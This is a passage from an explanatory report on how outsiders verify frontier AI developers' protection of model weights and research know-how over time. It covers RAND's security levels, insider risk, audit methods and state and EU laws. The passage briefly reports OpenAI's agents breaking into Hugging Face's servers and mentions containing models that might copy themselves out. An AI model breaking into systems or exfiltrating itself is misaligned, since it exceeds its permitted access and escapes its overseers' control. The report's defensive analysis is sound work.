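# Independent verification of AI developers' security controls, insider safeguards and access restrictions over time

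## What is protected, from whom, and what verification over time means

Companies that train the most capable AI models promise to guard them against theft and to keep people with internal access from misusing them. Independent verification means that an outsider, such as an audit firm or a government institute, gathers evidence on whether the companies keep these promises and reports to people who cannot check for themselves, such as customers, insurers and regulators. Verification over time requires more than a single inspection, because an inspector who finds a safeguard working in March learns little about whether it works in August.

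Accountants and security testers have done this kind of work in other industries for decades. Outside checks on AI developers are new, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most rely on public information and publicly available products. Neither source shows past activity inside a company, such as who copied a file.

### What there is to steal or misuse

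Most attention has gone to protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study by an American non-profit research organisation, focuses on them because they are the product of the computing power, data and years of engineering that make training expensive. It cites estimates of $78 million in training costs for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who obtained the weights would avoid those costs and pay only to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Defenders have one advantage, because weights run to terabytes and copying that much data takes time and leaves traces.

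Developers also save intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights made during training, so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. A late checkpoint can be nearly as capable as the finished model and may not yet have gone through safety training. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the routes to theft, and warns that such a copy defeats otherwise comprehensive security.

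Research know-how differs from model weights in where it is kept and what a thief gains from it. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's work to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. They report that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in the talk *Security* that an insight may be only a couple of lines of code. Insights are kept on laptops, in chat channels and in people's heads. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a stolen training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore grade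 the two assets separately. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights, so a claim to have reached "level 4" means little unless the developer specifies the asset.

The protected assets also include internal models that run without the safeguards the public gets. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. It acknowledges that in the research stage the company cannot yet rely fully on a model's alignment to prevent harm, so it depends on restricting what the model can access. Someone with a login can misuse a model without copying it. The newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported April 2026 breach in which an unauthorised group used an outside contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model in limited release.

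Finally, the training pipeline is the code, data and machinery that produce the next model. It raises more concern about tampering than about theft. Thiergart argues that covert sabotage could set a developer back substantially even if its effects were at first too gradual to notice. RAND's study of model weight security did not cover integrity, so a developer that meets one of its levels has not made any claim about sabotage.

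### Why nobody can recall stolen weights

A developer cannot cancel stolen weights as a company cancels stolen passwords, or reverse the theft as a bank can sometimes reverse a fraudulent transfer, because weights work on any suitable hardware and need nothing further from the developer. Sella Nevo, who directed the RAND study, explained in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the developer's monitoring of its online service no longer matters after a theft, and that the thief can remove trained-in refusals by fine-tuning, a further round of training. The same is true of publicly released weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) contrasts them with Anthropic's Claude, where the company could find and ban accounts engaged in misuse because customers reach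 the model through systems that Anthropic oversees. A developer cannot cut off access to a copy on someone else's machines, and nobody can prove that a thief has deleted every copy.

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Nevo argues that a stolen model that can help someone do something terrible keeps that ability even after a better model appears. He grants that obsolescence matters for commercial and national competition, though he thinks theft could still give a country years of advantage. For a verifier, controls that prevent copying therefore deserve more weight than controls that detect it afterward.

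### Five attackers and five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attacks into five "operational capacities" (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind them. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker a system at each level should withstand. The table lists both, with the attacker's resources as rough upper bounds.

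| Level | Resources of the attack | Starting position | Typical actors | What the level asserts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 / OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | Can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| SL2 / OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Personal tools, no access | Professional hackers on low-priority targets | Can likely thwart most opportunistic professional efforts |
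| SL3 / OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources | Major attack infrastructure; for the insider, significant access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| SL4 / OC4 | 100 people from varied professions, a year, $10 million | Vast infrastructure, state resources such as intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | Can likely thwart most standard operations by such institutions |
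| SL5 / OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, $1 billion | State infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | Could plausibly be claimed to thwart most of these operations |

The wording of RAND's security levels becomes weaker at higher levels, and RAND attaches no probability to "likely" at any of them. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach and expected that developers would need help from the national security community to reach it. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

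An insider is an employee, contractor or member of a supplier's staff who has legitimate access and steals, sabotages or misuses what they can access, whether by choice or because someone coerces or tricks them. The scale includes insiders only from SL3. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2, but the SL2 threat model leaves them out, so a developer's claim to meet SL2 doesn't cover threats from its own staff. AI agents with internal access fit the scale poorly because the capacities it uses describe human operations. Thiergart urges developers to treat capable models as a new type of insider threat. The idea is no longer hypothetical, since in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

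RAND also lists security measures for each level, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the highest. A developer can install every measure on RAND's list and still fall short of a level, because RAND defines each level by the attacker that the developer's security must withstand. RAND describes its list as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

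The available assessments of leading developers' security levels are informed estimates. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, said on 30 May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much lower. She presented this as her own reading because companies did not publish the information. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, written in 2026, calls the security of leading companies "broadly equivalent" to SL3. The contractor episode in the same essay casts some doubt on that judgement but does not refute it, because RAND's levels concern the theft of weights, whereas the intruders reportedly gained use of a model. On protecting know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest only that most developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. RAND itself calls deciding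 which real systems meet which requirements difficult and even controversial.

### Four questions about one rule

A hypothetical developer has 120 people eligible for access to its weights. Over twelve months it logs 10,000 access sessions, holds 52 weekly access reviews and transfers weights to outside data centres 4 times. A control is a specific measure meant to prevent or detect a security failure. One of this developer's controls is a two-person rule, under which nobody may copy weights out of storage until a second authorised person approves. An outsider can ask four separate questions about this rule, and evidence that answers one rarely answers another.

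A rule requiring approval for transfers of model weights may be badly designed and fail even if everyone obeys it. This can happen if a manager can choose a subordinate as the approver, if the approver sees only a ticket number, or if the rule covers finished weights but not checkpoints. A reviewer can find such faults by reading documents and interviewing engineers, without examining any transfers.

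Some rules exist only in a policy document, so the inspector checks whether the storage system enforces them. If a rule requires more than one approval to make a copy, the inspector reads the system's settings and attempts a copy with only one. A refusal shows that the rule was in force that day.

To test whether the control operated all year, which auditors call operating effectiveness, the examiner starts from the population, the complete set of occasions on which the control should have worked. Here that is every copy out of storage during the twelve months. The developer reports four. For each one, the examiner checks that the second person was eligible on that date and approved before copying began; a copy without a valid approval is a deviation. The examiner also needs evidence that no fifth copy took place. If engineers had switched the rule off for nine days in August while they moved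 the storage to new hardware, the control would still have passed inspections in March and December. The examiner can check all four transfers, but would face the problem of sampling with 10,000 sessions.

Four correct approvals are almost no evidence that the control would stop a capable attacker. A criminal group could take over two employees' laptops and approve its own request. A better-equipped attacker could exploit a flaw in the storage software and copy the weights without making a request, so the approval record would contain no sign of the theft. A year with no detected intrusion doesn't settle the question either. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders hid access for themselves in a company's widely used software updates and, according to Nevo, went undetected for about 14 months, longer than the developer's reporting period.

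How well a two-person rule protects against insiders depends heavily on how many people have access, which the rule itself does not specify. Nevo imagines 50 employees with full read access to the weights, each of whom the chief executive trusts at 98%. The chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, a little over a third. For 120 people it falls to about 9%. A two-person rule helps because a lone thief now needs a partner. But on the same assumption, the chance that at least two of the 120 are willing is still about 69%, and an outside recruiter who pays both of them spares them the risk of finding each other. With only 20 people, that chance drops to about 6%. The 2% is Nevo's illustration, not a measurement, and the calculation treats people as independent of one another, which colleagues with a shared grievance are not. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should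 have access. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### Audits, opinions and simulated attacks

People use the words for outside checks loosely. Brundage and colleagues reserve *verification* for confirming whether a specific claim is true, and use *evaluation* for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. They define an *audit* as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, to give assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Unlike an evaluation, which can stop at a measurement, an audit has to reach a conclusion that others may rely on.

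For an attestation report, management makes a written claim, for instance that two authorised people approved every copy of the weights during the year, and an independent accountant tests the claim and signs an opinion on it. (Hardware attestation is different. It is a chip's cryptographically signed statement about the software it is running.) In certification, a certifying body declares that an organisation conforms to a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for managing information security, and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with lighter checks in between. An organisation can conform to the standard and still suffer a theft. A red-team exercise is an authorised simulated attack that tests the defences and the defenders' response. Of these methods, it gives the most direct evidence of whether a control would stop an attacker, but only for the routes the team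 tried with the time and skill it had.

Opinions also differ in how much work the examiner does to support them. For *reasonable assurance*, the examiner gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion low, though not zero, then states directly that the controls operated effectively. For *limited assurance*, the examiner does less, mostly interviews and analysis of summaries, and reports having found nothing to suggest the claim was wrong. For the two-person rule, limited assurance might involve talking to the head of security and reviewing a list of the four transfers, while reasonable assurance would require checking the storage logs and approval records behind that list.

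Accountants also distinguish between Type 1 and Type 2 reports, and this distinction matters most for verification over time. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls, and whether the organisation has put them in place, at one date. A Type 2 report also covers how effectively the controls operated throughout a stated period, often six or twelve months, and lists the examiner's tests and any deviations found. A competent Type 2 examination should catch the nine days in August that a Type 1 report dated 31 December would miss. In both, the examiner assesses the controls that management has described, not whether a foreign intelligence service could get round them.

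### How findings go out of date

A Type 2 report covering January to December usually reaches its readers some time after the period ends. By then, people have joined and left the list of 120, an update has changed the storage software, and a new data-centre operator may have brought in its own staff. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct conclusion can start to mislead readers in some ways only days or weeks after the auditor reaches it.

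A developer's security controls can change drastically. OpenAI reports that after the Hugging Face incident it significantly restructured its internal research systems, with tighter limits on what models may do, virtual machines to isolate their work and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Any finding from June 2026 about those systems would describe an arrangement the company has since replaced.

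A control can also weaken because attackers change, even if everything at the developer stays the same. Thiergart noted in May 2025 that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown vulnerability in the core of the Linux operating system, which people had until then considered a high bar for a model. More capable models are also more valuable to steal, so last year's security level may not be enough against the attackers that this year's weights attract.

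The finding that the rule operated in a given year remains true unless new evidence overturns it, but it stops being grounds for inferring that the rule still operates. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach explicit assumptions to each finding and let it expire automatically when one of them fails. For the two-person rule, the assumptions might be that the weights stay in the same storage system, the approval software has not changed, and no single administrator can edit the list of approvers. Under these assumptions, the finding would have expired on the first day of the August move to new hardware.

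## Turning a security promise into claims that can be tested

Developers tend to state their security commitments too generally to test. For instance, Google DeepMind's safety framework has recommended controls broadly in line with a RAND security level that depends on what a model can do. An examiner cannot tell from this which machines to check, which months matter or what record would prove the statement wrong. Before testing starts, somebody has to break the commitment into smaller claims that each specify an asset, the boundary around it, a control, the period covered, who is responsible for the control, and the evidence the control should leave.

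Published lists rarely describe controls specifically enough to test them. RAND's table of controls for model weights, for example, includes the advice to verify the integrity of weights "regularly". A developer that checks every night and one that checks every other year could both claim to follow it. *Threats & Controls*, from the industry group Open Source Security Foundation, more strictly defines a control as a specifically scoped safeguard with a clear objective, ideally accompanied by assessment requirements that evaluators can apply directly.

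A developer can make RAND's advice testable by filling in the details: "From 1 January to 31 December, the storage team compared the digital fingerprint of every finished model in the main storage cluster with a signed original each night, and kept the results." An examiner can ask for 365 dated results and look into any gaps.

### One promise worked through

Suppose the hypothetical developer promises that no single person can copy weights out of the protected environment. Testing that promise requires deciding what almost every word in it means.

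The developer should define "weights" to include checkpoints, fine-tuned variants, compressed versions and backups as well as the finished model, because a thief could run any of them. The definition also needs a capability threshold, or the claim will extend to every small experimental model. In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation set that threshold.

The claim needs to specify whether the "protected environment" includes the outside data centres. If it does, the weights never left the environment in the year's 4 transfers, but the data centres' staff count among the people who might copy them. If it doesn't, each transfer is an exit, and the claim doesn't cover the weights after they arrive. The developer here excludes the data centres and writes a separate claim for each receiving site.

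A "single person" is one human, however many accounts that person controls. The phrase has to cover administrators, contractors and an employee who has borrowed a colleague's login. A separate claim needs to cover AI agents that work under their own credentials.

The word "can" is the hardest part of the claim to satisfy. If engineers switched off the approval rule for nine days in August, the claim was false for those nine days even if nobody copied anything. The weaker claim that no single person *did* copy weights might still be true, but it would need different evidence. If sessions were spread evenly over the year, about 250 of the 10,000 fell in those nine days, and an examiner would want to look at all of them.

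With these decisions made, the promise divides into six claims, all for the period from 1 January to 31 December.

| Claim | Asset and boundary | Control | Owner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inventory listed every copy of the weights | All weight files, on any storage the developer owns or rents | Nightly search for files that the inventory lacks | Head of storage | Dated search results, with an explanation of each unlisted file |
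| Two eligible people approved each transfer before copying began | Weights leaving for outside data centres | Storage system withholds the decryption key until both approve | Head of infrastructure | 4 requests, 8 approvals, times of key release, volume sent |
| No ordinary session offered a way to send weights out | Weights in use, up to the network edge | Sessions without file download; blocked outbound connections | Research platform lead | Records of 10,000 sessions; full history of the settings |
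| No administrator could disable or bypass these controls alone | Keys, approval software and backups | Second approval for any change | Security engineering lead | Change history; results of attempted changes by one person |
| Only people with a current need were eligible for access | The access list of up to 120 people | Weekly access review | Research operations manager | 52 reviews, removal records, personnel department's list of leavers |
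| No other large volume of data left | All data crossing the network edge, and all disks | Cap on outbound traffic; register of storage media | Head of network and physical security | Daily traffic counts; media register |

The owner explains any failure of the control, and should not be able to edit the records that would reveal one.

The traffic counts are a separate check on the approval system's figure of four transfers. If the model takes up 2 terabytes, four transfers account for 8 terabytes. If the counts show 10.5 terabytes beyond normal traffic, the developer has to explain the other 2.5, which is enough for another complete copy.

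A theft could occur even if all six claims were true, because the promise covers only people acting alone. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces RAND's list of attack routes, which includes bribery, extortion, getting a chosen candidate hired, and military takeover. The six claims cover bribery only if the attacker bribes one person, and they barely cover an outsider who finds a flaw in the storage software. The developer should state these exclusions beside the headline claim, so that people who read only that claim will see them.

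Research know-how needs separate claims because it also exists outside the boundary that protects the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal it and recommend limiting the number of places that hold a complete insight. A testable claim might be that nobody outside a named project team could open the full training recipe during the year. An examiner could check the permissions on the documents, but not what team members said in conversation.

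### What the available criteria supply

An examiner measures claims against criteria, and five sets are relevant here. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) adapts 262 controls from SP 800-53, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The SL5 draft adapts controls from the same catalogue. Accountants use the third set, the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), for SOC 2 reports, the usual Type 1 and Type 2 reports on security. The fourth is ISO/IEC 27001, the certification standard. The fifth is *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), in which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, gives auditors procedures for auditing companies that train models.

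| Criteria | What they cover | What they omit | What they leave to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's SL3 framework | 31 highly feasible attack routes open to organised criminals and insiders | Attackers above that level; assets other than weights | Any values left open in the adapted NIST controls |
| SL5 draft | Weights, research software, inputs and outputs; buildings, networks, chips, staff and suppliers | Most controls from existing high-security baselines; measures specific to misaligned AI | Which models count, which actions need two approvals, how often to test for data theft |
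| Trust Services Criteria | Security, with availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy as options | Any stated strength of attacker; requirements specific to weights | The system's boundary and the choice of controls |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages security risk, with 93 reference controls | Any stated strength of attacker; a published test of each control over a period | Scope, acceptable risk and which controls apply |
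| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | Audit steps for model providers, including training environments and model inventories | Sample sizes for reviewing models | What counts as representative or significant |

RAND intends developers to introduce the SL3 controls in stages over six to twelve months. It published them on 25 August 2026, so a developer that started that day with none in place would finish between February and August 2027 and would not have a full year of records until 2028. Until then, the claim needs to give a start date for each control. The framework is also narrower than RAND's 2024 study, which covered 38 attack routes according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. A developer could therefore meet all 262 controls and still leave unaddressed some routes that RAND thought less feasible.

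Many NIST controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill. One requires tests of whether data can be smuggled out but lets the organisation choose how often, and the SL5 draft does not specify a frequency. A test every five years would satisfy the wording. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, has dealt with this problem by setting values itself and publishing them in its *Rev5 Control Guidance*. Developers and their examiners could agree on a similar list for weights. Until they do, the report should state the value the developer chose, so that readers can judge it.

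The SL5 draft also has developers follow a subset of the US government's requirements for secure rooms. The subset depends on whether they choose to protect only weights and encryption keys or also guard against sabotage and theft of methods. Two developers could therefore build quite different facilities and cite the same standard, so a claim to meet it should state which threats the developer planned for. It should also state which edition of the underlying catalogue, NIST SP 800-53, the developer used, because NIST added controls and revised old ones in Release 5.2.0, which it finalised in August 2025.

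NIST warns against inferring equivalence from tables that map one security framework to another, because the correspondences are not always one-to-one and the analysis behind them can be subjective. A developer with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate therefore cannot rely on such a table alone to show that it already meets most of SL3. Both frameworks might contain a control on privileged access, for example, while only one requires a second person's approval.

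For the invented developer, the most useful part of the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines is a procedure for establishing the population of models to sample from. The auditor obtains a list of every model the company built or changed during the period, then compares it with the training job logs, code repositories and deployment systems. A model that was trained but never registered should show up in the training logs. The same comparison would test the claim about the weight inventory, since every completed training job should have produced files that the inventory lists. The guidelines then call for a "representative sample" but don't specify its size.

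### What developers' existing certificates establish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all advertise SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certification to business customers, who mainly want to know what happens to the data they send. A report can accurately describe how a company handles that data without covering where it stores its model weights. The name of a certificate does not show whether weight storage and training systems are in scope at any of the three companies.

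To find out what a SOC 2 audit covered, a reader needs the report's description of the system, which management writes and the company normally shares only under a confidentiality agreement. For ISO/IEC 27001, the equivalent documents are the scope statement on the certificate and the statement of applicability, in which the organisation lists the controls it has adopted and justifies excluding others. The Cloud Security Alliance instructs auditors to obtain these reports and confirm that they cover training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. It says they should also check whether the audits cover major changes, such as a new model architecture, and whether independent auditors verified that earlier faults were fixed.

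The SL5 draft names four activities that require direct access to weights: training, inference (running the model to produce answers), fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability (research into a model's internal workings). A verifier can also check whether a system description covers all four. A description that mentions only a service for customers covers just part of inference.

Suppliers' controls are another common gap. Under the "carve-out" method, a SOC 2 report leaves out the controls that a supplier runs, such as a data-centre operator's guards and door locks. If the invented developer had a report that found no problems with its customer-facing service but excluded outside data centres, the accountant might have tested none of the six claims in full. The report would still provide some relevant evidence, for example that the company promptly removes leavers' accounts, if the same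 process governs access to weights. Unless its scope statement names the weight stores and training clusters, the report is weak evidence that the weights are protected from theft.

### Four ways to draw the boundary wrongly

Brundage and colleagues define an *abstraction error* as drawing a conclusion about a whole organisation from only part of it or a simplified version of it. In their view, risk arises from how digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices interact, so a rigorous examination of only one of these can still mislead. Such errors occur when the developer and the examiner agree on the scope, before testing begins.

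An audit that examines only the flagship system misses its successor, which may already be in training on a different cluster and is worth more to a thief. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached its "Critical" capability level or that OpenAI expects to reach it. An audit of released products could not test that commitment.

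Configuration drift occurs when a system's settings gradually move away from the ones the examiner reviewed. An engineer opens a network connection for an urgent job and forgets to close it, or an update restores a default. Drift becomes a scoping error when the scope names particular machines. If the invented developer had defined its environment as "storage cluster A", the move to new hardware in August would have taken the weights out of scope, and the examiner could have spent the autumn checking the security of a cluster that no longer held them. A better definition is "every system that holds readable weights", because it still covers the weights after engineers move them.

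Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. Suppose that the storage system releases weights to an approved testing service, the testing service can write error files to a shared folder, and the shared folder is copied to a cloud account every night. Each arrangement could pass its own review, yet together they give the weights a route to the cloud account. Thiergart and colleagues describe the same weakness in AI chips, where an attacker could combine operations that the developer had authorised individually to extract data. They add that the threat models for commercial chips exclude physical attacks. An examiner who accepts a chip's hardware attestation therefore learns which software it is running, but not whether someone has physically tampered with it.

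Securing the product but leaving research systems weak is perhaps the hardest error to avoid, because research needs freedom that a product doesn't. Customers reach a model through a narrow interface, while researchers load the weights, alter them and run unfinished code beside them. The SL5 draft deals with this by dividing the network. Weights stay in "weight enclaves", where only tested and signed code may run and nobody may write code interactively. Elsewhere on the network, code can run without full human review, including experiments that AI models write and carry out on confined machines. The division protects the weights only while they stay inside the enclaves, and the enclaves' stricter rules don't protect research methods in the wider network. If a developer let staff open weights from an ordinary notebook program, the controls on the customer interface would not slow an insider.

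### Checklists and outcomes

Criteria can specify a list of controls or a result, such as "a criminal group could not take the weights". With a list, engineers know what to build, two examiners will look at roughly the same things, and buyers can compare developers. Breadth matters too, because a thief needs only one gap. RAND wrote in 2024 that avoiding significant gaps requires implementing a broad set of practices comprehensively.

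A list of controls can hide a serious gap because each item is scored separately. A developer that meets 261 of 262 controls scores above 99%, even if the missing control is the one that stops an administrator from exporting the encryption keys. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", and they want auditors to be able to set their own criteria instead of confirming the company's chosen approach. This makes audits harder to game but also harder to compare with one another.

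Readers care about results, but operating records alone can't establish them. The most defensible arrangement makes the result the top-level claim and requires the developer to argue, as in the worked example, that its controls close every route it claims they close. The examiner can then use lists such as RAND's to search for routes the developer forgot.

In a few cases a control is so closely tied to the result that an examiner can measure both. Thiergart and colleagues require hardware that limits how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that copying the weights would take impracticably long even if nobody noticed the attempt. For a 2-terabyte model, a limit of about half a megabit per second would stretch the copying over a year. An examiner can measure the flow, inspect the device and check the argument's assumptions. A thief who compressed each number in the model from 16 bits to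 4, with some loss of quality, would need only three months. Half a megabit per second carries only about 16,000 tokens of plain text a second, at four bytes each, so a developer that uses its models heavily would come under pressure to raise the limit. Their draft suggests summarising results and removing the model's intermediate reasoning before anything leaves the enclave. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted disks, which the limit does not cover, so the claim about disks needs its own control and records.

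## Laws and agreements that call for outside checks

Unless a law or contract requires otherwise, a developer writes its own security claims and decides whether outsiders may test them. By late 2026, several governments had set requirements, mostly that developers publish their plans. Illinois has the only AI law in the United States that requires outside audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper's briefing *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), and the requirement does not start until 2028. The table compares the main laws that apply to developers, and its US rows follow the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

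| Law | Developers covered | Security duty | Regular outside audit | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | None, but the European Commission can investigate | The Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
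| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow practices for securing unreleased weights | Every year from 2028 | State officials and the public, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 53 | Same revenue threshold | Similar | None | No audit result; the public sees the developer's plan | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same revenue threshold | Similar | None | No audit result; the public sees the developer's plan | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

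The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*), and the governor signed it in July 2026. The law requires each large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). This requirement therefore covers tampering, which RAND's security levels leave out, but it does not mention training methods or other research know-how.

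An independent auditor must then report whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper reads the audit duty as covering only the section on frameworks, while the other law firms read it more broadly. The audit covers the security of model weights under either reading.

The auditor measures the company against promises the company wrote. If the invented developer promises weekly access reviews in its framework, an auditor can check that all 52 took place and report any that are missing, but if it promises only "regular" reviews, 30 in a year might pass. A law that makes written promises enforceable gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep them vague, and SB 315 sets no minimum security level to counter this. The auditor would also have to judge whether nine days in August without the two-person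 rule counted as a material deviation.

Under the Illinois law, the duties to have a framework and to have it audited both start on 1 January 2028. An audit covering a full year of compliance could therefore not end before December 2028, and the public would see the result in 2029.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to it. The developer could justify removing a precise account of a broken storage control, so state officials might learn that it deviated from its framework but not how.

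The maximum fine, $3 million, is 0.6% of the revenue at which the law starts to apply. Bad publicity and lawsuits may deter companies more than the fine. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's briefing, warns developers that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and litigation.

SB 315 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours. According to Latham & Watkins, these include unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, when death or injury results. That part of the definition would not require a developer to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, so an auditor cannot rely on the state's incident records to find out whether weights have leaked.

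### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased model weights against insiders and outsiders. It does not require an independent audit. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims.

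Two further California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, regulate the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that from January 2029 nobody in California may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, without registering with the state. To register, an auditor submits details of its business, certifications and procedures. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign to an audit anyone who held material responsibility for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months. SB 813 adds an optional, more demanding tier of state-approved "independent verification organisations".

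Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor, but they have an incentive to do so because an audit can help reduce their legal liability if their AI causes harm. Audits will thus be voluntary in California, which will have a register of auditors. Illinois will require audits but will have no register of people qualified to do them.

California may go further. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to bring forward some of the deadlines by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verification organisations inside frontier companies. Two months later the state published recommendations for new legislation, including security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). These proposals do not yet require any developer to admit an auditor.

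New York's RAISE Act requires AI developers to register, publish a framework and report incidents within 72 hours. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the state has also set up a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate the safety and security of advanced AI systems and help a new state office review companies' frameworks. Such a review covers how controls are designed, but not how they operate over the year.

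### The European Union

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

The Code's safety and security chapter is more specific about theft than the American laws. Each signatory has to state which attackers its security should withstand, and these must include at least insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. These are roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3. The chapter lists measures including a register of every place that holds weights, background checks on people who could reach them, and confining models that might copy themselves out. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The duty lapses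 once a company releases the weights, and it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download.

Signatories to the Code describe their security to the EU's AI Office in reports that the public may see only in summary. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including theft of its weights, within five days of learning of it, even if nobody has been hurt. Kahn (2026) notes in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that the Code calls for companies to give external evaluators free access to test models. But testing how a model answers dangerous questions does not show who has copied its weights. The Code lists security reviews and simulated attacks as ways to gain assurance, but it does not require a signed opinion on whether controls worked throughout a fixed period.

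The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, order a company to restrict or withdraw the model, and impose fines. The power to demand documents matters most for checking security over time, because the Commission could request a year of approval records. The Commission decides when to use these powers, and the Act does not require it to examine any company every year.

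### Federal proposals and voluntary promises

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, so customers and regulators can't use it to demand an auditor's findings.

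Congress is considering stronger measures. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, includes provisions for independent audits and a uniform national standard, according to Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that the bill would also place outside evaluators inside the companies and that OpenAI supports it. None of the federal audit proposals had become law when Tam surveyed them in *United States* in late 2026.

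The developers' own policies vary in what they promise about outside review:

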